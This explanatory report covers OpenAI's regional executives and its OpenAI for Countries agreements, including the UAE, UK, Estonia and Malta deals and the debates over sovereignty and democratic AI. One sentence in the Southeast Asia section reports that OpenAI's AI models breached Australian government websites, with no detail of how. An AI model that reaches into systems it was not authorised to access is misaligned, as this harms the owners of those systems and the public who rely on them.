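# OpenAI's country heads and the OpenAI for Countries program

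## OpenAI's offices abroad and the people who run them

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in 2022. In *OpenAI が辿るビジネスの変遷*, written for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, Abe (2026) describes the consumer business as "freemium", meaning that anyone can use a basic version for free and some people pay for more. Companies and public bodies buy separate versions for their staff, or pay to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

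Outside the United States, an OpenAI country head manages sales, partnerships with local firms and the office staff in one national market. The title is president in Japan, general manager in Korea and managing director in India. A policy lead deals with regulators and ministries. George Osborne, the former UK chancellor, heads OpenAI for Countries, a program that OpenAI announced in May 2025, and handles its agreements with national governments. An agreement may be a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. Some of the agreements concern data centres and are named Stargate, after the building project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025.

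In practice the jobs overlap. OpenAI's newest country heads are responsible for "regulatory engagement" as well as consumer growth and sales, so a minister in Delhi or Canberra may hear from the country head, a policy specialist and Osborne's team.

OpenAI opened its first foreign offices in London and Dublin, and its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024. By May 2025, when it set up a subsidiary in Korea, it also had offices in Singapore, Paris and Brussels, and Jie (2025), in *Seoul becomes OpenAI’s latest hub amid rising ChatGPT use*, counted 11 cities worldwide. It later opened offices in Seoul and, in November 2025, New Delhi. The Pioneer's *Sandhya Devanathan exits Meta after a decade to join OpenAI* (2026) also lists Sydney as a recent opening.

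Six executives hold the main regional and national posts.

| Name | Post | Start | Previous employer | Base | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiran Mani | Managing director, Asia-Pacific | June 2026 | JioStar | Singapore | Jason Kwon |
| Emmanuel Marill | Managing director, Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Announced April 2026 | Airbnb | Paris | Probably Kwon |
| Tadao Nagasaki | President, Japan | April 2024 | Amazon Web Services Japan | Tokyo | Unclear, possibly Mani |
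| Kim Kyoung-hoon | General manager, Korea | September 2025 | Google Korea | Seoul | Unclear, possibly Mani |
| Prabhjeet Singh | Managing director, India | Due September 2026 | Uber India | India | Mani |
| Sandhya Devanathan | Vice president, Southeast Asia and Australia | October 2026 | Meta | Singapore | Mani |

### Japan

When OpenAI (2024) announced its Tokyo office, it named Nagasaki as president. He was to lead "commercial and market engagement efforts" and build a local team for sales, communications, operations and global affairs, which is the company's term for policy and government work. The Japanese text of the announcement describes his own job only as sales and business development.

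Nagasaki has spent most of his career selling American technology to Japanese organisations. According to Geodesic Capital's *Tadao Nagasaki*, a short biography, he earned a mathematics degree at California State University, East Bay, in 1993, joined the computer maker Dell in 1998 and moved in 2000 to F5 Networks, a networking company, whose Japanese arm he ran from 2006. In 2011 he became country leader of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and stayed for twelve and a half years. Geodesic Capital credits that period with nearly 4,000 jobs and several trillion yen of investment in Japan, though speaker biographies tend to give generous figures. Sources differ slightly on when he moved to OpenAI. GRIC's *SESSION SPEAKERS*, a conference listing, gives March 2024, a month before the public announcement.

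At the launch, OpenAI had two million weekly users in Japan, and Nagasaki expected the Tokyo office to have 10 to 20 employees by the end of the year, PYMNTS reported. Local businesses got early access to a version of GPT-4, then the company's leading model, that OpenAI had tuned for Japanese and that ran up to three times faster than its predecessor. Daikin, Rakuten and Toyota Connected were already customers, as was the city of Yokosuka, which had given almost all its employees access to ChatGPT. Of those employees, 80% reported higher productivity, though this was their own impression rather than a measure of their output.

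In September 2025 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told reporters in Tokyo that the consumer business in Japan had quadrupled in a year, according to BCN (2025), a trade paper. By then OpenAI's Japanese office had decided to reach corporate customers through large Japanese companies that already served them. NTT Data, an IT services group, had become OpenAI's first reseller in the country that April. In November 2025 OpenAI and the SoftBank group launched a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, to sell a package called Crystal intelligence, which SoftBank (2025) described as combining OpenAI's latest products with the work of fitting them into a company's systems. The venture planned to offer it only in Japan, from 2026. Fujitsu made a separate arrangement with OpenAI, focused on manufacturing, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. According to *Fujitsu to accelerate AI transformation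 in Japan’s enterprise sector*, Fujitsu develops and sells products based on OpenAI's models and in exchange gets access to the latest ones.

Hitachi had already announced a collaboration with OpenAI when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Japan in autumn 2025, a trip that AXIS's *How we live with AI as a “neighbor”* recounts. Under a further agreement in June 2026, Hitachi will use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to untangle ageing software in mission-critical systems and will get early access to frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI and SoftBank held an event on defending Japan's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks that use AI. SoftBank (2026) described such attacks as a threat to essential services.

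It is harder to tell how much daily use these agreements have produced. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Partner Director, Tokyo* seeks someone to "accelerate and scale existing signed partnerships" and to connect OpenAI with its partners' sales and technical teams. This suggests that OpenAI has signed more agreements than its staff can put into practice.

The office's best-known public customer is the Digital Agency, which is responsible for the Japanese government's digital services. On 2 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the agency would offer government employees Gennai, "a new AI tool powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology". This description overstates OpenAI's role, because Gennai is the government's own platform, on which staff can choose among many AI applications. In slides from January 2026, the Digital Agency (2026) dated Gennai's agency-wide use to 7 May 2025, five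 months before OpenAI's announcement. One of the ten applications that staff used most between May and July 2025 was Gemini Playground, named after Google's rival model.

OpenAI gained a place on the platform. The Japan Times reported that the agency was considering developing an application jointly with OpenAI, and that other parts of government might adopt the services from fiscal 2026 once the services met a security standard. OpenAI committed to seeking certification under ISMAP, the government's security assessment program for information systems.

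Gennai has since expanded quickly. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials have access to it by May 2026, and the trial that began that May was for about 180,000. But the government is taking care to limit OpenAI's role. The Digital Agency's May progress report, *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), commits the agency to choosing language models developed in Japan, to support the country's autonomy in AI. A cabinet plan of July 2026, reproduced in the agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), calls for a system that does not depend too heavily on any one company or model.

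OpenAI also does policy work in Japan. In March 2026 it published *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users*, a safety plan for the Japanese market, where many young people already use AI for reports and language study.

Geodesic Capital and GRIC both listed Nagasaki as president of OpenAI Japan in 2025, and he is likely to continue in the post through December 2026. It is unclear whether he reports to Kiran Mani, the new managing director for Asia-Pacific. cioNetworks' *OpenAI Appoints Kiran Mani to Lead Asia-Pacific Operations* (2026) lists Japan among the markets where Mani will pursue expansion, corporate sales and partnerships, but this does not make Mani the head of OpenAI Japan. Nagasaki would most naturally report to Mani, as the heads for India and Southeast Asia do, but he had been in his job for two years before the regional post existed, and companies sometimes leave reporting lines unchanged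 in such cases.

### Korea

OpenAI set up its Korean subsidiary in May 2025 and appointed Kim Kyoung-hoon as its first general manager that September. Kim studied computer engineering at Seoul National University, earned an MBA at Duke and worked for the consulting firm Bain & Co. before joining Google Korea in 2015. He became its country director in 2021. *OpenAI names ex-chief of Google Korea to head Korean unit* (Jie, 2025) describes his task as working on partnerships and the growth of the Korean AI industry.

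Kim took over a market with a small population that was unusually willing to pay. In May 2025 OpenAI said Korea had more paying subscribers than any country except the United States, and that its weekly users had increased more than four and a half times in a year. Kim later said Korea led the world in paying users per person.

Kim made the per-head claim at his first press conference, on 4 December 2025, which The Asia Business Daily covered in *OpenAI Korea Chief*. Google had just released Gemini 3 Pro, which reviewers rated above ChatGPT, and Altman had declared an internal "Code Red" to concentrate staff on improving the product. Kim called the alert a motivation, then discussed business customers. The construction company GS Engineering & Construction was giving employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and the telecoms operator LG Uplus was about to launch an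 automated telephone agent that used OpenAI's technology. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services arm, was to become OpenAI's first official sales partner in Korea. The contract was due that month, and more partners were to follow early in 2026. OpenAI takes much the same approach in Japan, with a local integrator between it and the customer.

Kim also spoke about data centres. The Stargate team from OpenAI's American headquarters had been in Seoul that week to meet Samsung and SK, two conglomerates that together make a large share of the world's memory chips. Kim said OpenAI wanted partners because it had "limited capacity for direct investment" and relied on companies with more capital, such as Oracle and SoftBank. By his account, the visiting team discussed infrastructure with the two groups, while he asked headquarters to launch or test new programs in Korea before other places.

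### India, Southeast Asia and Australia

In India, by contrast, OpenAI hired for policy first and named a country head two years later. Pragya Misra joined in April 2024 as its first employee there, and initially built relationships, led policy and government work, and established the company's presence. In June 2026 OpenAI named Prabhjeet Singh, the outgoing president of Uber's business in India and South Asia, as managing director. Singh had been an associate partner at the consultancy McKinsey before joining Uber as head of strategy in 2015 and becoming president in 2020. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*, wrote that Singh would start in September and report to Mani. He is responsible for consumer growth, corporate adoption, partnerships, operations and dealings with regulators.

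Misra has since moved to the commercial side too. Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026) reported her announcement on 17 November 2026 that she would become head of business development for India and South Asia. She called India "ChatGPT's largest country". Five months earlier, OpenAI had called it the second-largest market after the United States, with 100 million weekly users. India may have overtaken the United States since then, or the two statements may rest on different measures. The second possibility matters more to a managing director responsible for sales, because a country can easily lead in users and trail in revenue.

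OpenAI created the role of vice president for Southeast Asia and Australia for Sandhya Devanathan, who works from Singapore and reports to Mani, according to Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI names most senior Australian and SEA leader as APAC expansion accelerates*. Her remit is almost word for word the same as Singh's. She came from Meta, where she had worked since 2016, most recently as vice president for India and Southeast Asia. She started at OpenAI in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Sandhya Devanathan to Lead Southeast Asia and Australia*, which cites the Bangkok Post.

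In the month Devanathan started, OpenAI apologised because its AI models had breached Australian government websites, and it promised to respond faster to any similar incident. Sanghyun Lee, its most senior policy executive in the region, was also leaving, six months after joining from Google in April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026). The reasons were unclear and OpenAI declined to comment. Lee had handled policy and government relations in Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia, so Devanathan had to deal with the regulatory problem in Australia without the specialist who would ordinarily have handled it.

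### The regional managing directors and the case of Europe

Until 2026, OpenAI had few executives between its country heads and headquarters. When Kim took the Korean job in 2025, Oliver Jay welcomed him on OpenAI's behalf. Jay was international managing director, a title that didn't specify a region. OpenAI then made two regional appointments within a month of each other.

Mani was appointed in March 2026, to start in June. He had worked at Google, Microsoft and IBM and then led digital strategy at JioStar, the Indian streaming and television venture of Reliance Industries and Disney. He reports to Jason Kwon, who was OpenAI's chief strategy officer when the Korean subsidiary opened. cioNetworks gave India, Japan, Southeast Asia and Australia as examples of Mani's markets. It did not mention Korea, but an Asia-Pacific director would probably have a say in one of the company's best-paying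 markets.

OpenAI then appointed Emmanuel Marill as its first managing director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa on 22 April. He works from Paris and came from a similar regional job at Airbnb. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026) placed the hire in the context of growing political unease in Europe about dependence on American AI. Marill probably reports to Kwon, as Mani does, but the main evidence for this is that he and Mani have matching titles.

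Marill doesn't fit a popular view of OpenAI's offices abroad. The Next Web's *OpenAI hires Meta’s Sandhya Devanathan to lead Southeast Asia and Australia* argued that Asia is getting "country managers with revenue to find" while Europe gets a legal entity and a policy team. It cited user figures that put Indonesia and the Philippines among ChatGPT's top ten countries, without naming any European country. It also cited the reasons given for choosing Dublin, which were market access, an English-speaking workforce and a settled corporate tax position.

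The claim is weak. TNW counted Devanathan as the third senior regional appointment in six months, after Mani and Singh, but left out Marill, an Airbnb regional chief whom OpenAI hired in the same period. Someone with that background is an unlikely choice to run a policy office, and OpenAI attributed the hire to rising demand for ChatGPT and Codex. TNW's own figures for Dublin do not fit the claim either. OpenAI is expanding there from just over 100 staff towards 350, in 88,000 square feet of offices, and the new jobs are in engineering and support. Some of those staff will no doubt work on European law, but legal work alone would not require that much space.

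The contrast is also too simple on the Asian side. Misra did policy work in India for two years before the country had a managing director, Lee's post covered government relations from Seoul to Sydney, and Singh's and Devanathan's duties both include dealing with regulators.

TNW is more accurate on timing. The Tokyo office had a president from the day OpenAI announced it. The London and Dublin offices are older, but OpenAI did not have a managing director for Europe until April 2026.

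## Data-centre agreements with governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, whose first American site was then under construction in Abilene, Texas. Many governments, according to OpenAI (2025), had asked for help in building "their own Stargates". The company offered them four things and asked for a fifth in return:

- A data centre in the country, which OpenAI would help to build. The country could then keep its data at home and adapt AI to that data in private.
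- A customised ChatGPT for citizens, in the local language and suited to the local culture, to improve health care, education and public services.
- Continued work on security and safety controls for the models, including the physical security of the data centres.
- A national start-up fund, with money from OpenAI and from local investors.
- In return, investment by the partner country in the expansion of Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership".

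OpenAI wanted 10 projects with countries or regions in the first phase, though by 2026 the program had turned more towards education and training. OpenAI planned to make the agreements "in coordination with the US government". In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained that the US government would help determine where OpenAI's technology could go because it controls exports of advanced technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* described the arrangement, from a European point of view, as cooperation under American leadership rather than independence.

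Lehane expected the agreements to differ. Some countries already had data centres that needed adapting for AI, and others would start from nothing. He suggested in Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* that some might only want a model for a specific purpose.

### How an agreement works

Governments and companies usually sign separate documents. The government gives the project political backing, sometimes through a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and companies arrange the construction among themselves. In the UAE, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, and six companies then announced the data centre. In Argentina, President Javier Milei and his officials met an OpenAI delegation, but a private developer, Sur Energy, signed the letter of intent with OpenAI.

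The local company builds the site and finds most of the money. This suits OpenAI, which looked to Samsung and SK in Korea because it had little capital of its own to invest. Nvidia supplies the chips. OpenAI is the site's operator, its customer, or both.

The industry calls such a customer an "offtaker", a term from the energy business for a buyer who agrees to take a plant's output before the plant exists. A developer can borrow against a firm promise from an offtaker. OpenAI's public promises have been much less firm. In the UK it agreed to "explore offtake", and in Argentina it welcomed "the potential opportunity to become an offtaker". In its UAE announcement, OpenAI did not specify how much computing it would buy.

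A project may also need American permission to import the chips. This was the main obstacle for the UAE, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced technology to the country over its close ties to China (Gulf Today, *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres*, 2025).

### Stargate UAE

On 22 May 2025, two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced the program's first agreement, Stargate UAE, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. The announcement describes SoftBank's role only vaguely.

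Stargate UAE is planned to have 1 gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, on a campus meant to reach 5 gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts would come in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Gulf Today. The capacity is far more than the UAE itself could use, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population.

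OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It is unclear what this added, since people there could already use the free version. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the joint release mentions a start-up fund.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were probably not all running by early December 2026. A year earlier, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had promised them for the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June the target had moved to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In August, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* relayed a report that the site was starting to come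 online in phases, so part of it may well be in use. But EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), in late October, and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), in mid-November, both described the 200 megawatts as still to come. Neither is a strong source, but an opening on this scale would probably have been widely reported.

The war with Iran has complicated the rest of the plan. After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its location, near an air base that houses American troops.

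Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the whole campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt, which costs $30 billion, would go ahead at the original site with added protection. The other four would probably be spread around the country, with some facilities underground. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned", and OpenAI reported "good progress".

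Money also flows from the UAE to the United States. OpenAI described the agreement as "dual investments", pairing the Abu Dhabi site with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites, but did not say how much would go to the American sites. MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, also bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Lee (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE is thus OpenAI's host, customer and shareholder, which gives OpenAI strong reasons to keep the Emirati government content.

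Some politicians and analysts in Washington who favour a hard line on China objected to the project on national-security grounds, fearing that advanced chips, or the models running on them, might reach China through the UAE. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for the chips.

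OpenAI replied with a short paper on security, published ten days after the program's launch. It promised that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval and that it would assess the risks before deploying each new model. It also said that it was working with the officials who oversee export controls and that some advanced models might be too risky for certain locations. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they depend on OpenAI to enforce them, and the paper includes no role for an outside inspector.

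### Whether a local data centre makes AI sovereign

OpenAI and its partners describe these projects as sovereign AI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty". The claim is partly true, and how true depends on what a country wants to control.

A country may want its data stored within its borders, which OpenAI now offers to business and education customers in ten places, including the UAE and the UK. It may also want the model to run there, so that a ministry's questions and the answers are not processed on chips abroad. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists only three places where this is possible: the United States, Europe (excluding the UK) and, since August 2026, the UAE. This helps Emirati hospitals and banks that must keep their records in the country.

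In August, GPT-5.2 was the only model customers could run inside the UAE, although OpenAI had already released the newer GPT-5.6 family. Image generation was unavailable. Some processing, such as logins and extracting text from uploaded files, could still take place outside the country.

A local data centre does little to give a country control over the system itself, which is the most demanding kind of sovereignty. Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford University, argued this in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant or subpoena can compel an American company to hand over data that it stores abroad. Schaake called this a "critical backdoor", which overstates the power, because the law requires legal process in a particular case and does not give the government general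 access. But she is right that moving the servers doesn't help, since the law applies to the company wherever its servers are.

Her other argument is stronger. In March 2025 Ukrainian officials lost access to satellite images from Maxar, an American company, while the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to negotiate. A government that built its public services on OpenAI's models could face the same kind of pressure, wherever the chips were located.

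Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to concerns about sovereignty at a forum in Malaysia on 28 May 2025, during a tour of Asia to promote the program. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he said. Most countries cannot afford to develop a leading model, so on this view their realistic options are to steer someone else's or have none. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, was more candid at the same forum: "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get." He suggested that governments use open-source models, which anyone can download and run, for some of their services.

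Kwon's image is a fair description of the arrangement, but it leaves OpenAI in control of the engine. OpenAI can change the engine, withhold a newer one or take it away, and it also limits how far a country may steer. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI's policy on national versions of ChatGPT, allows changes to language and tone but not to "the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, G42 would still have a very large data centre and could run other models in it. A country that only buys subscriptions has no such fallback, though the fallback is closer to bargaining power than to sovereignty.

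### Democratic AI and the UAE

The limits on steering matter more for OpenAI's other claim, that the program spreads democratic AI. In May 2025, OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles". Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

By that definition, the UAE was an odd place to start. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the monarchy a score of 18 out of 100 and classes it as "Not Free". Schaake also pointed to US State Department reports of political prisoners and widespread censorship there. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for democratic AI* describes the same mismatch.

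The objection became more concrete in February 2026, when *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were adapting ChatGPT for the UAE government. The new version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available to the public but would withhold some answers where Emirati law required it.

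OpenAI published its policy on national versions the same day. The policy bars any use of OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, in every country. Where the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. This is better than silent censorship, because a user in Dubai learns that the law has blocked an answer. But the promises about disclosure and balanced facts cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. They may not cover a version for government staff, and the UAE reportedly wanted that version to follow its own political line.

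OpenAI's broader defence of these agreements is that the alternative is Chinese technology. In OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), Lehane warned of China's "autocratic version of AI", and the company argued for building enough infrastructure that the world's AI would rest on American technology. Its security paper uses the phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI". Here "democratic" has come to describe where the technology is made. Stargate UAE easily meets that definition, and American officials may consider it a success if it keeps the Gulf from relying on Chinese models.

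It is a much worse fit for the definition OpenAI gave at the launch, which was about how governments use AI. OpenAI can refuse to supply a surveillance tool, but it has limited means of checking what a state does with ordinary office software. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it can help "democratic oversight institutions" scrutinise public agencies, but the UAE has few such institutions.

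The two claims also conflict, because giving the UAE more control over OpenAI's models makes the UAE's AI more sovereign but leaves OpenAI less able to keep the models' use democratic.

### Stargate UK

The British project had none of these political difficulties, but OpenAI has built much less in Britain. In July 2025 the company and the UK government signed a memorandum of understanding. Its non-binding commitments included exploring the use of AI in public services, developing sovereign AI in Britain and researching security.

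In September, during President Trump's state visit, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, announced Stargate UK, which would run OpenAI's models in Britain for public services, finance and national security. OpenAI would explore using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. The larger number is less than a third of what Gulf Today expected for the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

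On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Nobody had yet begun construction or applied for planning permission for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, the one site that Nscale had named at the announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

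The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that British industry pays more than four times as much for electricity as American industry does, and a new grid connection takes three to eight years. But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. The war with Iran may have raised the price since then, though OpenAI did not mention the war.

The regulatory complaint was about copyright. The government had wanted to let AI companies train models on protected works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders opposed this, and in March 2026 ministers put off a decision. The Next Web argued that a data centre in Britain could expose OpenAI to stricter British rules. This is possible, but Stargate UK was meant for running models that had already been trained, so rules on training should matter less there. Lord Clement-Jones,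 a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright disputes and plenty of other regulation.

OpenAI most likely paused the project when it did to save money. Bloomberg Law linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to control spending before listing its shares, and a foreign project with no firm contract is easy to cut. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the UK government, agreed that the listing mattered and thought OpenAI might also be pressing ministers for clearer support. The government said it was disappointed and was still talking to the company.

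OpenAI gave no date for a restart. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a separate British data-centre deal with Nscale, as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reported. OpenAI's British business customers can store their ChatGPT data in the UK but have no guarantee that the model runs there.

### Norway and Argentina

Nscale is also OpenAI's partner in Stargate Norway, announced in July 2025. Norway has the cheap electricity that Britain lacks, and Nscale still counted the country among its planned locations in spring 2026. It is unclear how much of the capacity OpenAI will use.

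Stargate Argentina is based on a letter of intent that OpenAI and Sur Energy signed in October 2025 to explore building a large data centre powered by clean energy. According to OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025), Sur Energy is responsible for assembling a consortium and finding a cloud company to join it, while OpenAI is only a possible customer.

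## Agreements on schools, ChatGPT access and training

In the second kind of agreement, a government adopts products that OpenAI already sells, usually with some training, and OpenAI gains users it would otherwise have to win individually. These agreements are much cheaper than a data centre and quicker to start. Since January 2026 they have made up a larger part of OpenAI for Countries.

### The Davos expansion

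On 21 January 2026, at an event alongside the World Economic Forum in Davos, OpenAI added six areas in which it would work with governments: education, health, AI skills and certificates, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, presented them as options to suit each country's needs. Some were little more than ideas. The disaster work, for example, included talks with South Korea's water authority about a real-time warning system, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. OpenAI was still promoting data centres in Davos, but countries without cheap power or a rich investor could now sign agreements in these other areas.

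RTÉ reported that eleven countries had joined by then, each on different terms. Malta, Singapore and Chile have signed since, which probably brought the total to at least 14 by December 2026. The total depends on what counts as joining. The first eight education partners plus Britain, Norway and Argentina also come to eleven, but that count includes Italy, whose partner is a conference of university rectors, and Argentina, whose project rests on a letter of intent with a private developer.

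OpenAI based its case for the expansion on a study of what it calls the capability overhang, the gap between what AI systems can do and what people use them for. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared ChatGPT users by how many reasoning tokens their questions used. Reasoning tokens are the small pieces of text a model generates while it works towards an answer, and harder questions usually take more of them. A typical "power user", at the 95th percentile, used about seven times as many as the typical user. Across the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Wealth did not fully explain the differences. Vietnam and Pakistan, for example, were among the heaviest users of agentic tools, which carry out tasks in several steps.

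Both figures are probably accurate, but they measure something narrower than the overhang because they compare users with one another rather than with what the models could do for them. The heaviest users of a product can be expected to use it several times as much as the typical user. Because the data come only from ChatGPT, a country whose engineers prefer Google's models or Chinese ones would appear to lag. Some of the gap between countries may also reflect how many people pay for a subscription.

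Osborne wrote that the differences "already translate into real productivity gains". The study's evidence is that workers who use the more advanced features report saving more time. They may well be right, but their jobs may also suit AI better, and an hour saved raises output only if the worker does something useful with it. A model can also reason at length and get the answer wrong. OpenAI conceded that greater capabilities "alone do not lead to productivity benefits", and the same is true of greater use. OpenAI proposes that countries use its products more, so governments would do well to treat the study as market research.

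### Four agreements compared

| Country | OpenAI provides | The government provides | Legal form | Known cost | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu and help in adapting it | Schools, teacher training, half the budget | Probably a service contract | €4 million for the whole pilot year | Access for about 20,000 pupils and 4,600 teachers |
| Malta | ChatGPT Plus for one year | A university course and distribution | Agreement with confidential terms | Not public | About 32,000 people through the course |
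| Singapore | More than S$300 million, a lab, training | Public-sector projects and training schemes | Memorandum of understanding | No Singaporean contribution announced | Some teaching tools and workshops; progress on the lab unclear |
| Chile | Training and advice for start-ups | A ministry in which to try the tools | Non-binding memorandum | None set | Signature only |

**Estonia** has gone furthest. Its AI Leap program, which a foundation runs with the education ministry and private backers, began with pupils in grades 10 and 11 and their teachers. Pupils use an app based on ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for schools and universities. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the ministry, local university researchers and OpenAI adapted ChatGPT Edu together. Ivo Visak, AI Leap's chief executive, has described the aim as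 "a pedagogically guided alternative to widely used commercial AI models", though the app itself runs on a commercial model.

Apolitical reported that the pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is about €160 for each pupil and teacher. It is unclear how much of the budget OpenAI received.

In January OpenAI counted more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in Estonia, and in May just over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. The January figure included the public universities, which probably explains why it was higher. In November Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education, reported that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year.

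Not everyone with access could use it. Between February and April 2026, a student in the program interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools and described the visits in *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' weekly Õpetajate Leht. The gap between schools surprised the student most. In some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password.

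**Malta** offers a year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version for individuals, to people who finish a course on what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly. They get the subscription "at no cost to them", according to OpenAI (2026), which announced the agreement on 16 May. The University of Malta wrote the course, and a public agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, handles distribution.

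More than 29,000 people registered and started within seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By November about 32,000 had finished, roughly 6% of Malta's population. That is a good result for a voluntary course after six months, but far fewer people than OpenAI's headline suggested when it promised ChatGPT Plus "to all citizens". It is also unclear how many of those who finished used the subscription.

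The phrase "at no cost to them" leaves open who pays. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the Maltese government has refused to publish the agreement because it contains commercially sensitive information. Silvio Schembri, the minister responsible, offered to show it to an opposition member of parliament in confidence. The agreement probably contains a price or a discount, since a gift would leave little to keep secret. Without the text, Maltese taxpayers cannot tell what they are paying for each subscription, and other governments cannot use Malta's terms in their negotiations.

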